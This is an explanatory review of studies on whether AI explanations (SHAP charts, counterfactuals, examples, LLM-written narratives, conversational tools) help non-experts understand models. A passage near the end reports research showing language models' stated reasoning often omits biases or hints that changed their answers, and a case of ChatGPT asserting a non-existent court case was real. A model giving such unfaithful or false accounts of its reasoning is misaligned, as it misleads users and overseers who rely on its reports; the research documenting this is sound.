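Coloured cards and sliding controls are little help to people who can't see them. Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues reviewed 79 studies from 2019 to 2024 that tested explanations on users (*Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, 2025). SHAP appeared in 33 of them and LIME in 30, usually as charts. Only three studies considered accessibility, mainly for colour-blind people, and only one of those reported any participants with a visual impairment. Most evidence on how people read these explanations therefore comes from people who can see them.

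The researchers then built a prototype that works with screen readers, software that reads a page aloud. The prototype uses simple and detailed versions of SHAP and LIME to explain predictions of city traffic. On the advice of six accessibility experts, the researchers added a written description to each chart. They also corrected one of LIME's default charts, which showed a "negative" label even when no feature had a negative score. For the detailed SHAP plot, they added keyboard controls and a sound for each data point.

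Ten people with sight loss signed up to try the prototype, but only three took part fully, two of them blind and one with low vision. All three thought the simple versions gave a better overall understanding, although the detailed ones contained more information. One still found the detailed SHAP plot difficult, even with the description. Another said a blind person could read the information in a LIME table, but its significance was often unclear. Tables were hard to picture even when the software read out the row headings, and participants preferred paragraphs or short points.

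A study of three people can't establish what blind users in general need, as Peixoto and colleagues acknowledge. The session also collected opinions without testing understanding, so the simple versions may only have seemed clearer. But the participants' comments point to a problem that sighted readers also face. The description of the detailed SHAP plot told readers to check whether feature values were "more related to positive SHAP values". This made the chart accessible to a screen reader, but it explained how to read the picture and not what the chart meant for the traffic.

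### Is a satisfied reader a success?

*Designing and evaluating explanation user interfaces for complex Machine Learning systems* (Bove, 2023), a doctoral thesis that includes the insurance experiment, treats objective understanding and satisfaction as two dimensions of intelligibility. By that definition, the thesis concludes, both the notes and the interactive options made feature scores more intelligible, although people who had the interactive options answered no more questions correctly.

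There are reasons to count satisfaction. People may ignore an explanation they find unpleasant, even if they could learn a lot from it. A customer who finds out that gender doesn't affect the price has good reason to be pleased. Satisfaction may also reflect benefits the quiz didn't measure, such as being able to put the features one can change at the top of the page.

But a satisfied reader who is no better informed may stop asking questions. An insurer gains from satisfied customers whether or not they understand their prices, so an insurer that tests only satisfaction has little reason to look for misunderstandings. Satisfaction ratings may also rise just because readers were given extra material. A placebo like the one in the Airbnb experiment would test this by giving one group notes of the same length that contained nothing useful. If that group's satisfaction rose just as much, satisfaction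 would be a poor measure of the explanation's quality.

Higher satisfaction is therefore a success if the aim is to get people to use the page, but not if the aim is for them to understand the price or do something about it. The researchers could have tested the second aim by asking participants to find Marianne a cheaper policy.

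## Do counterfactuals and examples serve non-experts better?

Anyone trying to find Marianne a cheaper policy needs to know which change would lower her price, and SHAP scores don't show that. An insurer could instead give her a counterfactual explanation, which says what would have had to be different for the model to give another output. It could also show her similar customers and the prices they pay. People often like counterfactuals, perhaps because everyday explanations also say why one thing happened rather than another. But in experiments, neither counterfactuals nor examples have clearly helped people understand a model better than feature scores do.

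### How a computer finds a counterfactual

The computer searches for the case closest to the real one that gets a different output. For a rejected applicant x, it solves this problem:

find the case x′ with the smallest distance from x, such that the model approves x′ and x′ is possible for this person

The loan applicant with a low income and a missed payment has only three alternatives to try, and all of them fall below the bank's 50% cut-off.

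| Alternative case | Features changed | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate income | 1 | 30% | Approve |
| Clean payment record | 1 | 20% | Approve |
| Both | 2 | 10% | Approve |

The two single changes tie as the closest counterfactuals. Either would still be enough if the bank approved only risks below 40%, but with a cut-off of 25%, only the clean record would be enough. A counterfactual therefore holds for a particular model and cut-off, and the bank can change both.

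With numerical features, the developer has to decide how to measure distance, such as whether earning €2,000 more a year is a bigger change than borrowing €1,000 less. Developers often put all the features on a common scale, but equal changes on that scale may take very different amounts of effort.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, used rescaled features to explain predicted Dutch house prices. For each house, their software looked for the smallest changes that would lower the price by €50,000. They didn't let it change the house's postcode area, energy efficiency or status as a monument, or propose a construction date after 2024.

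Some searches for counterfactuals are much simpler. For an app that predicts whether a driver is over the legal alcohol limit, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, changed one feature in steps until the prediction flipped. For example, removing one unit of alcohol at a time might show that a driver who drank four units would have been under the limit with three. If changing the chosen feature never flipped the prediction, they picked another case. A bank can't skip customers whose predictions don't flip this way, so it may have to report changes to several features at once.

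### Which change should the bank report?

Both of the loan applicant's closest counterfactuals are true, but they are useful for different things. An applicant who really missed a payment can't undo it, but if the bank's records are wrong, "you would have been approved with a clean payment record" helps the applicant find the error.

Warren and colleagues point out that telling someone to reduce their age to get a loan isn't very useful. Developers can stop the search from proposing such impossible changes by holding features like age constant. But then the explanation can't mention age, even if a younger applicant with the same finances would have been approved. An explanation that mentions only income would leave out the fact that matters most to someone who suspects discrimination.

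One solution is to give people several different counterfactuals. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, developed a method for generating such sets and tested it on data that included a credit dataset. The method addresses the concern that a single counterfactual may be correct but name something the person can't change, when another change would also have worked. For the loan applicant, two counterfactuals would cover every way to get approved with a single change. A model with dozens of features may have thousands of counterfactuals, so someone still has to choose which to show. The bank could easily leave out the embarrassing ones without saying anything false.

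### Statements about the model and promises about the world

"With an adequate income, you would have been approved" describes what the model would have done with different data. An applicant could reasonably take it as a promise that the bank will approve them once they earn more. By then the bank may have retrained the model, and a new job may have changed other features, such as time with the current employer.

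People can also mistake a counterfactual for a claim about causes. A loan applicant may not care whether a higher income prevents default, as long as it gets the loan approved. But a patient who wants to avoid diabetes gains nothing from changing a model's prediction if the risk itself stays the same.

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people make this mistake. In their first experiment, 93 people advised a fictional friend, Tom, on how to raise his salary. They considered nine factors, some absurd as career advice, such as owning an office plant or renting a penthouse. One group just gave its opinions. Another knew that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have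 predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant.

People who read the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups. But their ratings of how well the factors predict salary were no higher than those of the group that saw only the prediction. This suggests that the counterfactuals made people see the factors as causes, not just predictors. In a second experiment, the effect was weaker when people were told that AI systems capture correlations, which aren't necessarily causes.

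The researchers invented the counterfactuals, and every one favoured the change, so the experiment doesn't show how often real explanations mislead people. It also didn't include feature scores, and someone who saw "office plant +20" might have made the same mistake.

### Counterfactuals against plain reasons

Warren and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals help people learn how a model behaves. Their 127 participants saw 40 cases from the drink-driving app, guessed whether each person was over the limit, and then saw the app's answer. One group also saw a counterfactual, another saw a causal explanation such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", and a control group saw only a description of the result. Everyone then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations.

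| Explanation | Correct predictions, both stages | Satisfaction (8 to 40) | Trust (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group's advantage over the control group was statistically significant, but it amounted to only about two more correct answers in every 40. The counterfactual and causal groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. This is a little surprising, because only the counterfactual explanation shows that three units would have been under the limit.

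People were much more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted the app more, even though their predictions were hardly any better. But counterfactuals did not score significantly higher than bare descriptions on satisfaction or trust. Part of the difference between counterfactuals and causal explanations may therefore be that people disliked causal explanations that told them little they couldn't already see.

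In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for artificial intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) compared the two kinds of explanation in four experiments with 731 people, covering drink-driving and an unfamiliar subject, chemical safety. People judged counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations but predicted the AI's decisions no more accurately with them. When people had to decide for themselves whether to drive or handle a chemical, those who had seen counterfactuals did better overall, but only because of the cases in which it was safe to go ahead. People who had seen causal explanations did better in the unsafe cases, so counterfactuals may simply have made people more willing to go ahead.

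### Categories and numbers

The type of feature affected accuracy more than the type of explanation. The drink-driving app used two categorical features (gender and whether the person's stomach was full or empty) and three continuous ones (weight, units of alcohol and time spent drinking). Between the first 40 cases and the second 40, people's judgements about the categorical features improved, but their judgements about the continuous ones did not.

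The improvement occurred whichever explanation people had seen, so it seems to have come from practice. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of values a feature can take matters more than its type. In the cases shown, time spent drinking took 60 values and weight took 36, while each categorical feature had only two.

Developers could therefore express more counterfactuals in categories, telling an applicant to move a credit score "from bad to good" instead of from 3.4 to 4.6. In *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, Warren, Smyth and Keane propose a method that favours categorical features. The doctoral thesis *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), which reports the drink-driving experiment and two larger ones, also concludes that people understand explanations about these features more easily.

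But categories that are easy to learn may be hard to act on. Someone with a "bad" score needs to know what score counts as "good". The feature people learned best in the experiment was gender, which would be useless in advice on getting a loan.

### Examples chosen for people who can't read the script

Example-based explanations show real cases from the data instead of describing the model. The simplest kind picks the cases most similar to the one in question, its nearest neighbours. A bank might show a loan officer three past applicants with similar incomes and payment records, along with whether they repaid. Unlike a SHAP chart, these examples give the officer evidence about whether such applicants repay. But the officer has to work out which similarities matter, and the most similar cases aren't always the most informative.

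Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, used feature importance to pick better examples. Their model reads handwritten digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. If it mistakes an oddly written digit for a 4, the nearest neighbours among its examples of 4 may be equally odd, which makes the mistake look reasonable. Their method instead shows typical examples of the digit that the model claims to see:

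1. LIME marks the regions of each image that matter most to the model, and the method keeps those that recur across 1,000 images of the same digit.
2. A second technique, based on Shapley values, discards regions that have little effect on the model's confidence across the whole class. The method then removes near-duplicates.
3. For each digit, the method builds a prototype from the median value of every pixel in the training images.
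4. It then shows the three training images that differ least from the prototype in the important regions.

A candidate image's score is the sum of the squared differences between its pixels and the prototype's in the important regions. The formula does not include the model's input image. As intended, the chosen examples were closer to the prototype than ordinary nearest neighbours were, but less similar to the input image.

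After a brief introduction to the digits, the researchers showed 36 images to 98 English speakers. The model had misread half the images. One group saw three nearest neighbours for each image, and the other saw three examples chosen by the new method. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the model was right.

| | Nearest neighbours | Examples chosen by important regions |
|---|---|---|
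| Agreement when the model was right | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Correct judgements overall | 65% | 70% |
| Seconds per image | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The new examples made people more sceptical of the model's errors without making them doubt its correct answers. Ford and Keane report the share of correct judgements only for the model's correct and incorrect answers combined, where the gain is about two images in 36. Every group saw examples, so the experiment shows that one way of choosing them is better than another, but not how much examples help compared with having none.

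The two groups gave similar ratings for helpfulness, trust and satisfaction. Both found the examples more helpful when the model was right, although examples are most valuable when they expose a mistake. The experiment also shows that importance scores can help non-experts who never see them. Readers only had to judge whether two shapes looked alike, without knowing what LIME had computed. A loan officer would find it harder to judge whether two applicants are alike in the ways that matter.

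### Rules against examples

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared examples with rules in two experiments of 45 people each. Participants without diabetes imagined having type 1 diabetes and needing to choose an insulin dose, with advice from a computer. One group saw the advice with a rule similar to a counterfactual, for example that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees and would have advised a normal dose above 30. A second group saw the advice with two past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which different advice had. A third group saw only the advice.

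The first experiment tested understanding. After 18 practice situations, participants predicted the system's advice in 30 new ones and named the factor that would decide it. People who had seen rules were better at naming the factor, while examples made no clear difference. Neither format significantly improved predictions of the advice. Rules also made people feel they understood the system better, but this feeling had almost no relation to how well they predicted its advice.

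In the second experiment, the advice was right only two-thirds of the time, and participants got feedback during practice. Those who saw rules or examples followed the advice more often than those who saw neither, whether or not it was right, but they made no more correct decisions. With only 15 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the fact that people followed the advice more without deciding better is a reason to be cautious about using examples to build trust.

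### Do people prefer them to feature scores?

Most of these studies compared counterfactuals or examples with each other, or with no explanation. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared both with feature scores. The 286 participants, who had no special training, answered 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary people. A virtual assistant suggested an answer to each question and was wrong five times. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation, or none.

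Participants rated how well they understood and could use the explanations on a 30-item questionnaire with totals from 30 to 210. Counterfactuals had the highest average at 177, followed by examples at 172, feature scores at 167, no explanation at 158, and a table of each answer's probability at 145. Counterfactuals did significantly better than no explanation, but the researchers report no significant difference between counterfactuals and feature scores.

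The type of explanation made no significant difference to how many questions people answered correctly, how often they followed the assistant or how much they trusted it. The researchers wrote all the explanations by hand, so the study tested ideal versions of each format. A real counterfactual method might produce less sensible explanations, which people might like less.

Preferences also depend on which other explanations are available. In *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (Bhattacharya and Stiglic, 2023), healthcare experts used a dashboard with several kinds of explanation. They preferred the ones built around patient data, which combined a local explanation with a global overview, to both feature scores and examples.

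### Do people understand the model better?

The house-price study by Röber and colleagues tests understanding more directly. Its 236 participants, nearly all with a degree, saw SHAP scores, a point counterfactual, an interval counterfactual or no explanation. The point counterfactual gave a single value for each feature, while the interval counterfactual gave ranges of values within which the model should still predict the lower price.

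Participants first estimated the real prices of 20 houses while seeing the model's predictions. Only the interval group did significantly better than the group without explanations. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, though Röber and colleagues describe intervals as superior. They also treat this task as a measure of understanding, although people could do well at it by copying the model. In a later task, the interval group did choose to rely on the model more often, except when the researchers hid some of the features.

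In between, participants had to predict the model's output for 20 more houses before seeing it, which was the better test of understanding. None of the explanations made a significant difference. Röber and colleagues cite the study by Silva and colleagues as one in which counterfactuals improved performance, but that study found no such improvement either.

People modestly prefer counterfactuals, mostly over causal explanations or no explanation, but counterfactuals have not been shown to improve objective understanding more than feature scores do. The evidence that people prefer examples is weaker, and whether examples improve understanding depends on how the developer chooses them. In Wang and Yin's results, counterfactuals also did not seem to help people trust a model to the right degree.

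However, these tests may be unfair to counterfactuals, because most of them asked people to predict new cases. An applicant who learns that an adequate income would have led to approval can't infer that a clean payment record would have worked too, but the fact about income may be all the applicant wanted. Counterfactuals should be most useful for choosing a change that alters the model's decision, yet none of these experiments asked people to choose a change themselves and then checked whether it worked.

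## Does putting the scores into words help?

Feature scores are usually shown as a chart, but a bank could put them into sentences, the form counterfactuals already take. Language models make this cheap enough to do for every customer. Readers like these written explanations, and in one experiment they also answered more questions about a model correctly. But fluent text can make people follow a prediction more often, whether or not the prediction is right. It also matters whether the text describes measured scores or is a language model's account of its own answer.

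### The format people prefer

In 2021, Szymanski and colleagues compared visual, textual and hybrid explanations among people with different levels of expertise. According to a summary in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), lay users preferred the visual explanations but often misinterpreted them, and did better with text. Hybrid explanations, which combined a chart with text, improved lay users' understanding compared with the chart alone.

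Other comparisons are less clear. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) reports that people with high expertise understood text better than a graph, but found no difference between the two formats for non-experts.

The format can also affect trust. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* cites research in which people trusted feature scores more as text than as a chart, possibly because the text was simpler. In its own healthcare study, a simpler way of scoring features did not clearly do better, and where it did, the researchers suspect the text format was responsible. When an experiment changes both the scores and the format, researchers can easily mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

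### From SHAP scores to a paragraph

Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, describe a two-part system for turning SHAP scores into text. The first part, the Narrator, sends the scores to a language model, which was GPT-4o in their tests. For the loan applicant with a low income and a missed payment, it would work like this:

1. Ordinary software computes the SHAP scores, without the language model.
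2. The software keeps the features with the largest scores, whether positive or negative, and writes each one as a name, a value and a score: (payment record, missed payment, +25), (income, low, +20).
3. It adds an instruction to turn this list into readable text, a note on what the three items in each bracket mean, and a line of context, such as "The model predicts the risk of default."
4. It adds a few sample narratives in the style the bank wants. Someone at the bank has to write about three to five of these by hand.
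5. The language model returns a narrative, such as "The missed payment raises the predicted risk by 25 points, and the low income raises it by another 20."

In the researchers' example, a house's 2,090 square feet of living space has a score of 16,382.07, and its second floor has a score of 16,216.99. The Narrator's sentence rounds these to $16,400 and $16,200.

The language model only puts the scores into words, which limits its opportunities to introduce errors, as the lead author explains in MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*. Another of the researchers argues in the same article that text spares developers from choosing which features to show. But the Narrator makes that choice when it keeps only the largest scores, before the language model writes anything.

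### Grading the paragraph

The second part of the system, the Grader, compares the narrative with the original scores. It grades three qualities with a language model and the fourth with a word count.

| Quality | What the Grader checks | Grade | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the values, scores and directions in the text are right | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Completeness | Whether the text covers every feature, with its value and direction | 0, 1 or 2 | 2 |
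| Fluency | Whether the style matches the samples | 0 to 4 | 1 |
| Conciseness | Whether the text is short for its number of features | 0 to 4 | 1 |

The total is the sum of each grade multiplied by its weight. Each quality contributes up to 4 points, so a perfect narrative gets 16. For conciseness, the developer sets a maximum number of words per feature. A narrative within the limit gets 4, one at least twice the limit gets 0, and the grade falls steadily in between. With two features and a limit of 15 words each, a 30-word narrative gets 4, a 45-word one gets 2, and a 60-word one gets 0. If the total is too low, the software can show the reader the ordinary chart instead.

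To test the accuracy grade, the researchers wrote 50 narratives and put a mistake in 16 of them. The Grader caught 15 of the 16 and wrongly failed one of the 34 accurate narratives, so its grades matched the researchers' 96% of the time. However, the researchers had adjusted the Grader's instructions using the same 50 narratives until agreement reached at least 95%, so the Grader would probably do worse on new narratives.

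The researchers then graded narratives from nine sets of examples covering house prices, students' results, poisonous mushrooms and malicious PDF files. They scored each quality in the table below out of 4.

| Samples given to the Narrator | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.3 |
| Five written by hand | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.7 |
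| One written by hand, three generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.0 |

Without samples, the narratives were accurate but long and stiff. Adding samples improved the style but lowered accuracy. Accuracy fell less when most of the samples were generated narratives that the Grader had already given full marks for accuracy.

Some of the lost points may have been the Grader's mistakes. In one set of PDF examples, it gave every narrative zero for accuracy under the two best settings. The researchers suspect this happened because the samples used words like "larger" and the Grader had no information about what size was normal. The Grader also failed an accurate narrative about a mushroom.

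A narrative can earn full marks and still mislead readers. "The low income raises it by another 20" matches the SHAP score exactly, but readers can mistake it for the effect of a change in income, just as they do with a bar, and it doesn't mention the base value. Zytek and colleagues had earlier suggested a middle grade for accurate but misleading text, yet the Grader's accuracy scale has only two levels. In their experiments, they graded the text but didn't measure what readers learned from it.

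### When a description becomes a story

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes descriptions, which restate scores in prose, from narratives, which organise them into a story of causes and effects. By that standard, the sentence about the loan applicant is a description. A narrative may be easier to follow, but the language model has to supply the causal connections because a SHAP table doesn't contain them.

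Martens, Hinns and colleagues introduced one such method, XAIstories, in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023). They gave GPT-4 the features, the SHAP scores and the prediction, and told it whether the prediction was correct. They asked it for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that used the largest scores and ended with a summary. They chose the short length and the summary partly because both can make a narrative more persuasive.

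Two of their published examples show what can go wrong. In one, a rejected loan applicant rents according to the table of features but lives in "their own house" in the story. Comparing the story with the table would catch this mistake. The other story is about a student who failed mathematics and whose poor health "could be affecting their ability to focus". A SHAP score can show that the model used the student's health, but not whether poor health made it harder for the student to concentrate.

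*How good is my story?* (2024) proposes checking these two kinds of content differently. A second language model extracts the story's claims, and those about the scores can be compared with the SHAP table. For assumptions that the table can't confirm, the paper explores perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. But a predictable statement can still be false. Most people would find it unsurprising that a sick student struggles to concentrate, even if this particular student didn't.

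### Convincing stories and correct answers

Martens and colleagues asked 66 lay users whether the stories were convincing interpretations of a model's predictions, and they said yes in 93% of cases. Among 36 data scientists, the figure was 78%. Five of the data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that weren't necessarily correct. Only 39% of the data scientists said the stories made them more confident in their own understanding, but 92% expected the stories to do so for a general audience.

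A related survey suggests that a written explanation can be convincing without containing much information about the model. Its 82 participants saw pictures that a computer had misclassified, such as a lighthouse labelled as a missile. In each picture, the researchers had found a part that changed the computer's answer when they blurred it, such as a cloud in the lighthouse picture. Participants wrote their own explanations and compared them with GPT-4's. When GPT-4 was told which part mattered, people found its explanation at least as convincing as their own 75% of the time. When it wasn't told, the figure was still 67%.

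The best evidence that stories help comes from another survey, in which 68 people acted as bank employees. They answered the same four questions twice, once with a SHAP plot and once with a story, for different loan applicants.

| Task | With a story | With a SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the model's reasons | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
| Say how changing two features would probably affect the decision | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
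| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Decide whether to give credit | 44.1% agreed with the model | 44.1% agreed with the model |

The first two differences were statistically significant, and the first was very large. The study's design probably explains part of that, because the stories ended with a summary and the question asked people to choose a summary. A summary would still be useful to a customer who only wants the main reason for a rejection, but the result doesn't show that people could predict what the model would do next.

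The second question comes closer to testing that, but SHAP scores can't answer that kind of question. Participants who got it right may have relied on common sense, or on a story that made the expected direction sound obvious.

Differences between the applicants may also have made some questions easier than others. People may have learned something from the stories, but the stories did not bring their credit decisions any closer to the model's.

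### The same charts with and without text

A developer can also keep the chart and put text beside it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* with 128 people recruited online. The seven scenarios included credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards, and each used a different display, such as a LIME chart, a SHAP beeswarm plot or a heat map. Everyone saw all seven displays twice, once without text and once with it, and the researchers randomised which set came first.

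GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the text from a picture of each display and some background on the model being explained. The text explained that model's purpose, the type of display, how to read it and what it showed in this case, then gave an analogy and a practical implication.

With the text, perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, from 3.61 to 3.96, and perceived trust rose by 0.26, from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose in all seven scenarios, most for the circuit-board heat map (0.53) and the beeswarm plot (0.41), which people had found hardest to understand without text. Gains were largest among people who used explanation tools least often. An earlier version of the experiment, with 63 people and text by GPT-4o, had similar results.

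Participants only rated their agreement with statements that they understood how the model worked and trusted its prediction. The study didn't test their understanding by asking them to read a value from a chart, predict an output or spot an error, so we can't tell whether they understood more or whether their extra trust was warranted. Those whose sense of understanding rose most also tended to gain the most trust. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that either real understanding or an illusion of it, like the illusion of explanatory depth, could produce this pattern.

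Some of the text also gave people reasons to trust the system that were unrelated to the case in front of them. The text for the circuit board cited accuracy gains from Senoner and colleagues' factory experiment, which the heat map doesn't show. The researchers had told the language model to include such improvements where available. A comparison group given text that praised the system without interpreting the display would have shown how much of the added trust came from the explanation.

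Another reason for caution is that some participants may have skimmed the text. They spent only about 5% longer on pages with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also weren't typical of ordinary users, since 59% said they used explanation tools at least weekly.

### Clinical reasons beside the scores

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested written explanations on 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about fictional patients before and after seeing a computer's advice. The advice came as a result alone, a result with SHAP scores, or a result with SHAP scores and a clinical explanation.

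Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical explanation. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), faculty members averaged 0.34 with the result alone, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with SHAP and the clinical explanation. Fellows averaged 0.61, 0.75 and 0.77, but the differences between these three averages could have been due to chance.

These doctors were domain experts, and the clinical explanation gave them reasons in medical terms, which is more than rewriting "+20" as a sentence would do. The study therefore supports adding relevant content more than it supports replacing charts with words. It also measured acceptance of the advice, which is desirable only if the advice is good. The doctors' trust and satisfaction were correlated with acceptance, but neither shows that they would have noticed a mistake.

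Some clinicians don't want more text. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, most of the cardiovascular professionals agreed that SHAP gave an excellent quick overview and was often sufficient. Eight wanted to combine several types of explanation, and some would look at a counterfactual explanation only when a prediction seemed doubtful.

### Asking follow-up questions

Readers who don't understand a written explanation can't ask it follow-up questions, any more than they could ask a chart. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built to address this by letting people ask about a model in ordinary language. The system interprets the question, runs a suitable explanation method and replies in words, such as by reporting how important a feature was or what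 change would alter the prediction. In the paper's evaluations, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use it over existing systems to understand a disease-prediction model, and 85% of machine-learning professionals agreed that it was easier to use.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether conversation also helps people decide when to follow a model's advice. Its 306 participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. For each applicant, they first decided on their own, then saw the model's advice and some explanations, and then could change their minds.

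Some participants explored the explanations on a dashboard and others through a conversation. Both gave access to five methods, which the researchers matched to questions people might ask:

| Question | What the person receives |
|---|---|
| How does this feature influence creditworthiness in general? | A chart of predictions as the feature varies |
| Which features mattered most to this prediction? | SHAP scores with a description |
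| What is the smallest change that would switch the prediction? | A counterfactual in words |
| What would happen with different inputs? | The model's prediction for an edited applicant |
| Which steps led to this prediction? | A path through a decision tree |

These methods cover six of the nine kinds of question that Liao and colleagues started with, whereas feature scores alone cover two. Yet the conversation and dashboard groups both clearly relied on the model too much, and the conversation improved understanding and trust only to a limited extent compared with the dashboard. The overreliance suggests that SHAP charts have faults besides answering the wrong question, since people with this much choice should otherwise have relied on the model more appropriately.

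In another version, language models powered the conversation, so people could type freely and get more polished replies. This made overreliance worse. He et al. suspect that both the dashboard and the conversation gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, and that more plausible replies strengthened it. The replies were still based on the results of explanation methods, so grounding a conversation in measured scores isn't enough to prevent overreliance.

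### Asking a model to explain itself

In Explingo, the language model describes scores computed for a different model, so anyone can check its text against the SHAP table. But a bank might instead ask a language model to assess the applicant and explain its own assessment. The reply could look just like an Explingo narrative, even though nobody has measured how much income or the payment record affected the assessment.

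Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that such a reply isn't an explanation of how the model reached its answer. The argument runs as follows:

1. A language model produces an answer by predicting one token after another.
2. When someone asks for an explanation, it produces more text in the same way.
3. It has no access to information about how it made the earlier predictions, such as the parameters and internal values involved.
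4. The new text therefore can't report that process. It only has the form of a justification.

Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't solve the problem, because the reasons are still predicted text, though asking for them may improve the answer. Sarkar calls such reasons "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe. In one of his examples, New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had given them was real. ChatGPT replied that the case was real and available in legal databases, but the case did not exist.

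The third step is the weakest. In a transformer, later tokens can draw on the key and value vectors of earlier ones, so some information from inside the model carries over. A model might also have learned to describe its own tendencies correctly without inspecting them, much as someone can know they are impatient without knowing how their brain works. The argument shows that a self-explanation isn't guaranteed to be faithful, but only experiments can show how often it is. Sarkar cites one study in which language models' own feature scores performed about as well as LIME's, and several in which models misdescribed their reasons.

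In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added a bias to multiple-choice questions, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the right answer was always "A". The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their stated reasons almost never mentioned it. Researchers test attention weights in a similar way.

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can influence the answer, but it can also leave out something that changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions and examined cases in which the models had used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones.

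### Who can check the text?

Even an unfaithful explanation could help if it contained facts or arguments that readers could use to judge the answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of self-explanations on 320 people. GPT-4o predicted whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course, and gave its reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. A comparison group saw only the predictions. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

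None of the explanations clearly improved accuracy. People followed the model significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and much of that increase came when the model was wrong. About 30% of participants beat the model's accuracy with the prediction alone, 31% with neutral explanations and 23% with either persuasive style, though these differences could be due to chance. Participants who saw the extremely persuasive text followed the model less than those who saw the milder versions, so it seems to have put some people off.

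A study of skin disease published in August 2026 tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, AI assistance made the lay users more accurate, but largely because they deferred to it. They trusted a language model's explanations whether the explanations were right or wrong, and found vague or generic ones more convincing. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that this effect was much weaker in people with clinical training but didn't disappear. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the physicians performed best when they saw only the prediction.

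Explanations helped in another medical experiment, a 2026 study by Spitzer and colleagues in which physicians made radiology diagnoses with a language model's help. According to a summary by MCML, a German centre for machine-learning research, step-by-step reasoning improved the physicians' performance by 7.2% compared with an answer alone, and by 9.7% compared with a list of possible diagnoses. The researchers concluded that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors.

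The results may differ because some texts gave people more to check than others. A physician can compare each step of an argument with the scan, even if the steps don't reflect what the model computed. A vague explanation offers nothing to compare, and a lay user may be unable to check even a precise one. This would fit Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify an answer, but none of these studies tested it directly.

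Sarkar proposes presenting self-explanations as arguments for and against an answer, with a warning that they don't describe how the model produced the answer. The skin-disease study also suggests asking people to commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. That may help, because seeing an explanation first increased reliance. But participants in the loan experiment by He and colleagues also decided on their own first and still followed too much wrong advice.

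## Can non-experts learn from a language model's internal workings?

A language model's account of its own reasoning is easy to read but may not match what happened inside the model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability read the values a model computes at each layer and change some of them to see what happens. In recent experiments, people with no training in machine learning used these techniques themselves, and they complained more about the software than about the ideas. This is surprising because non-experts misread even bar charts of a few features, and a language model can have billions of parameters. It is unclear how much the participants learned, and even less clear whether they could tell why a model had given a particular answer.

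### Reading a state and changing it

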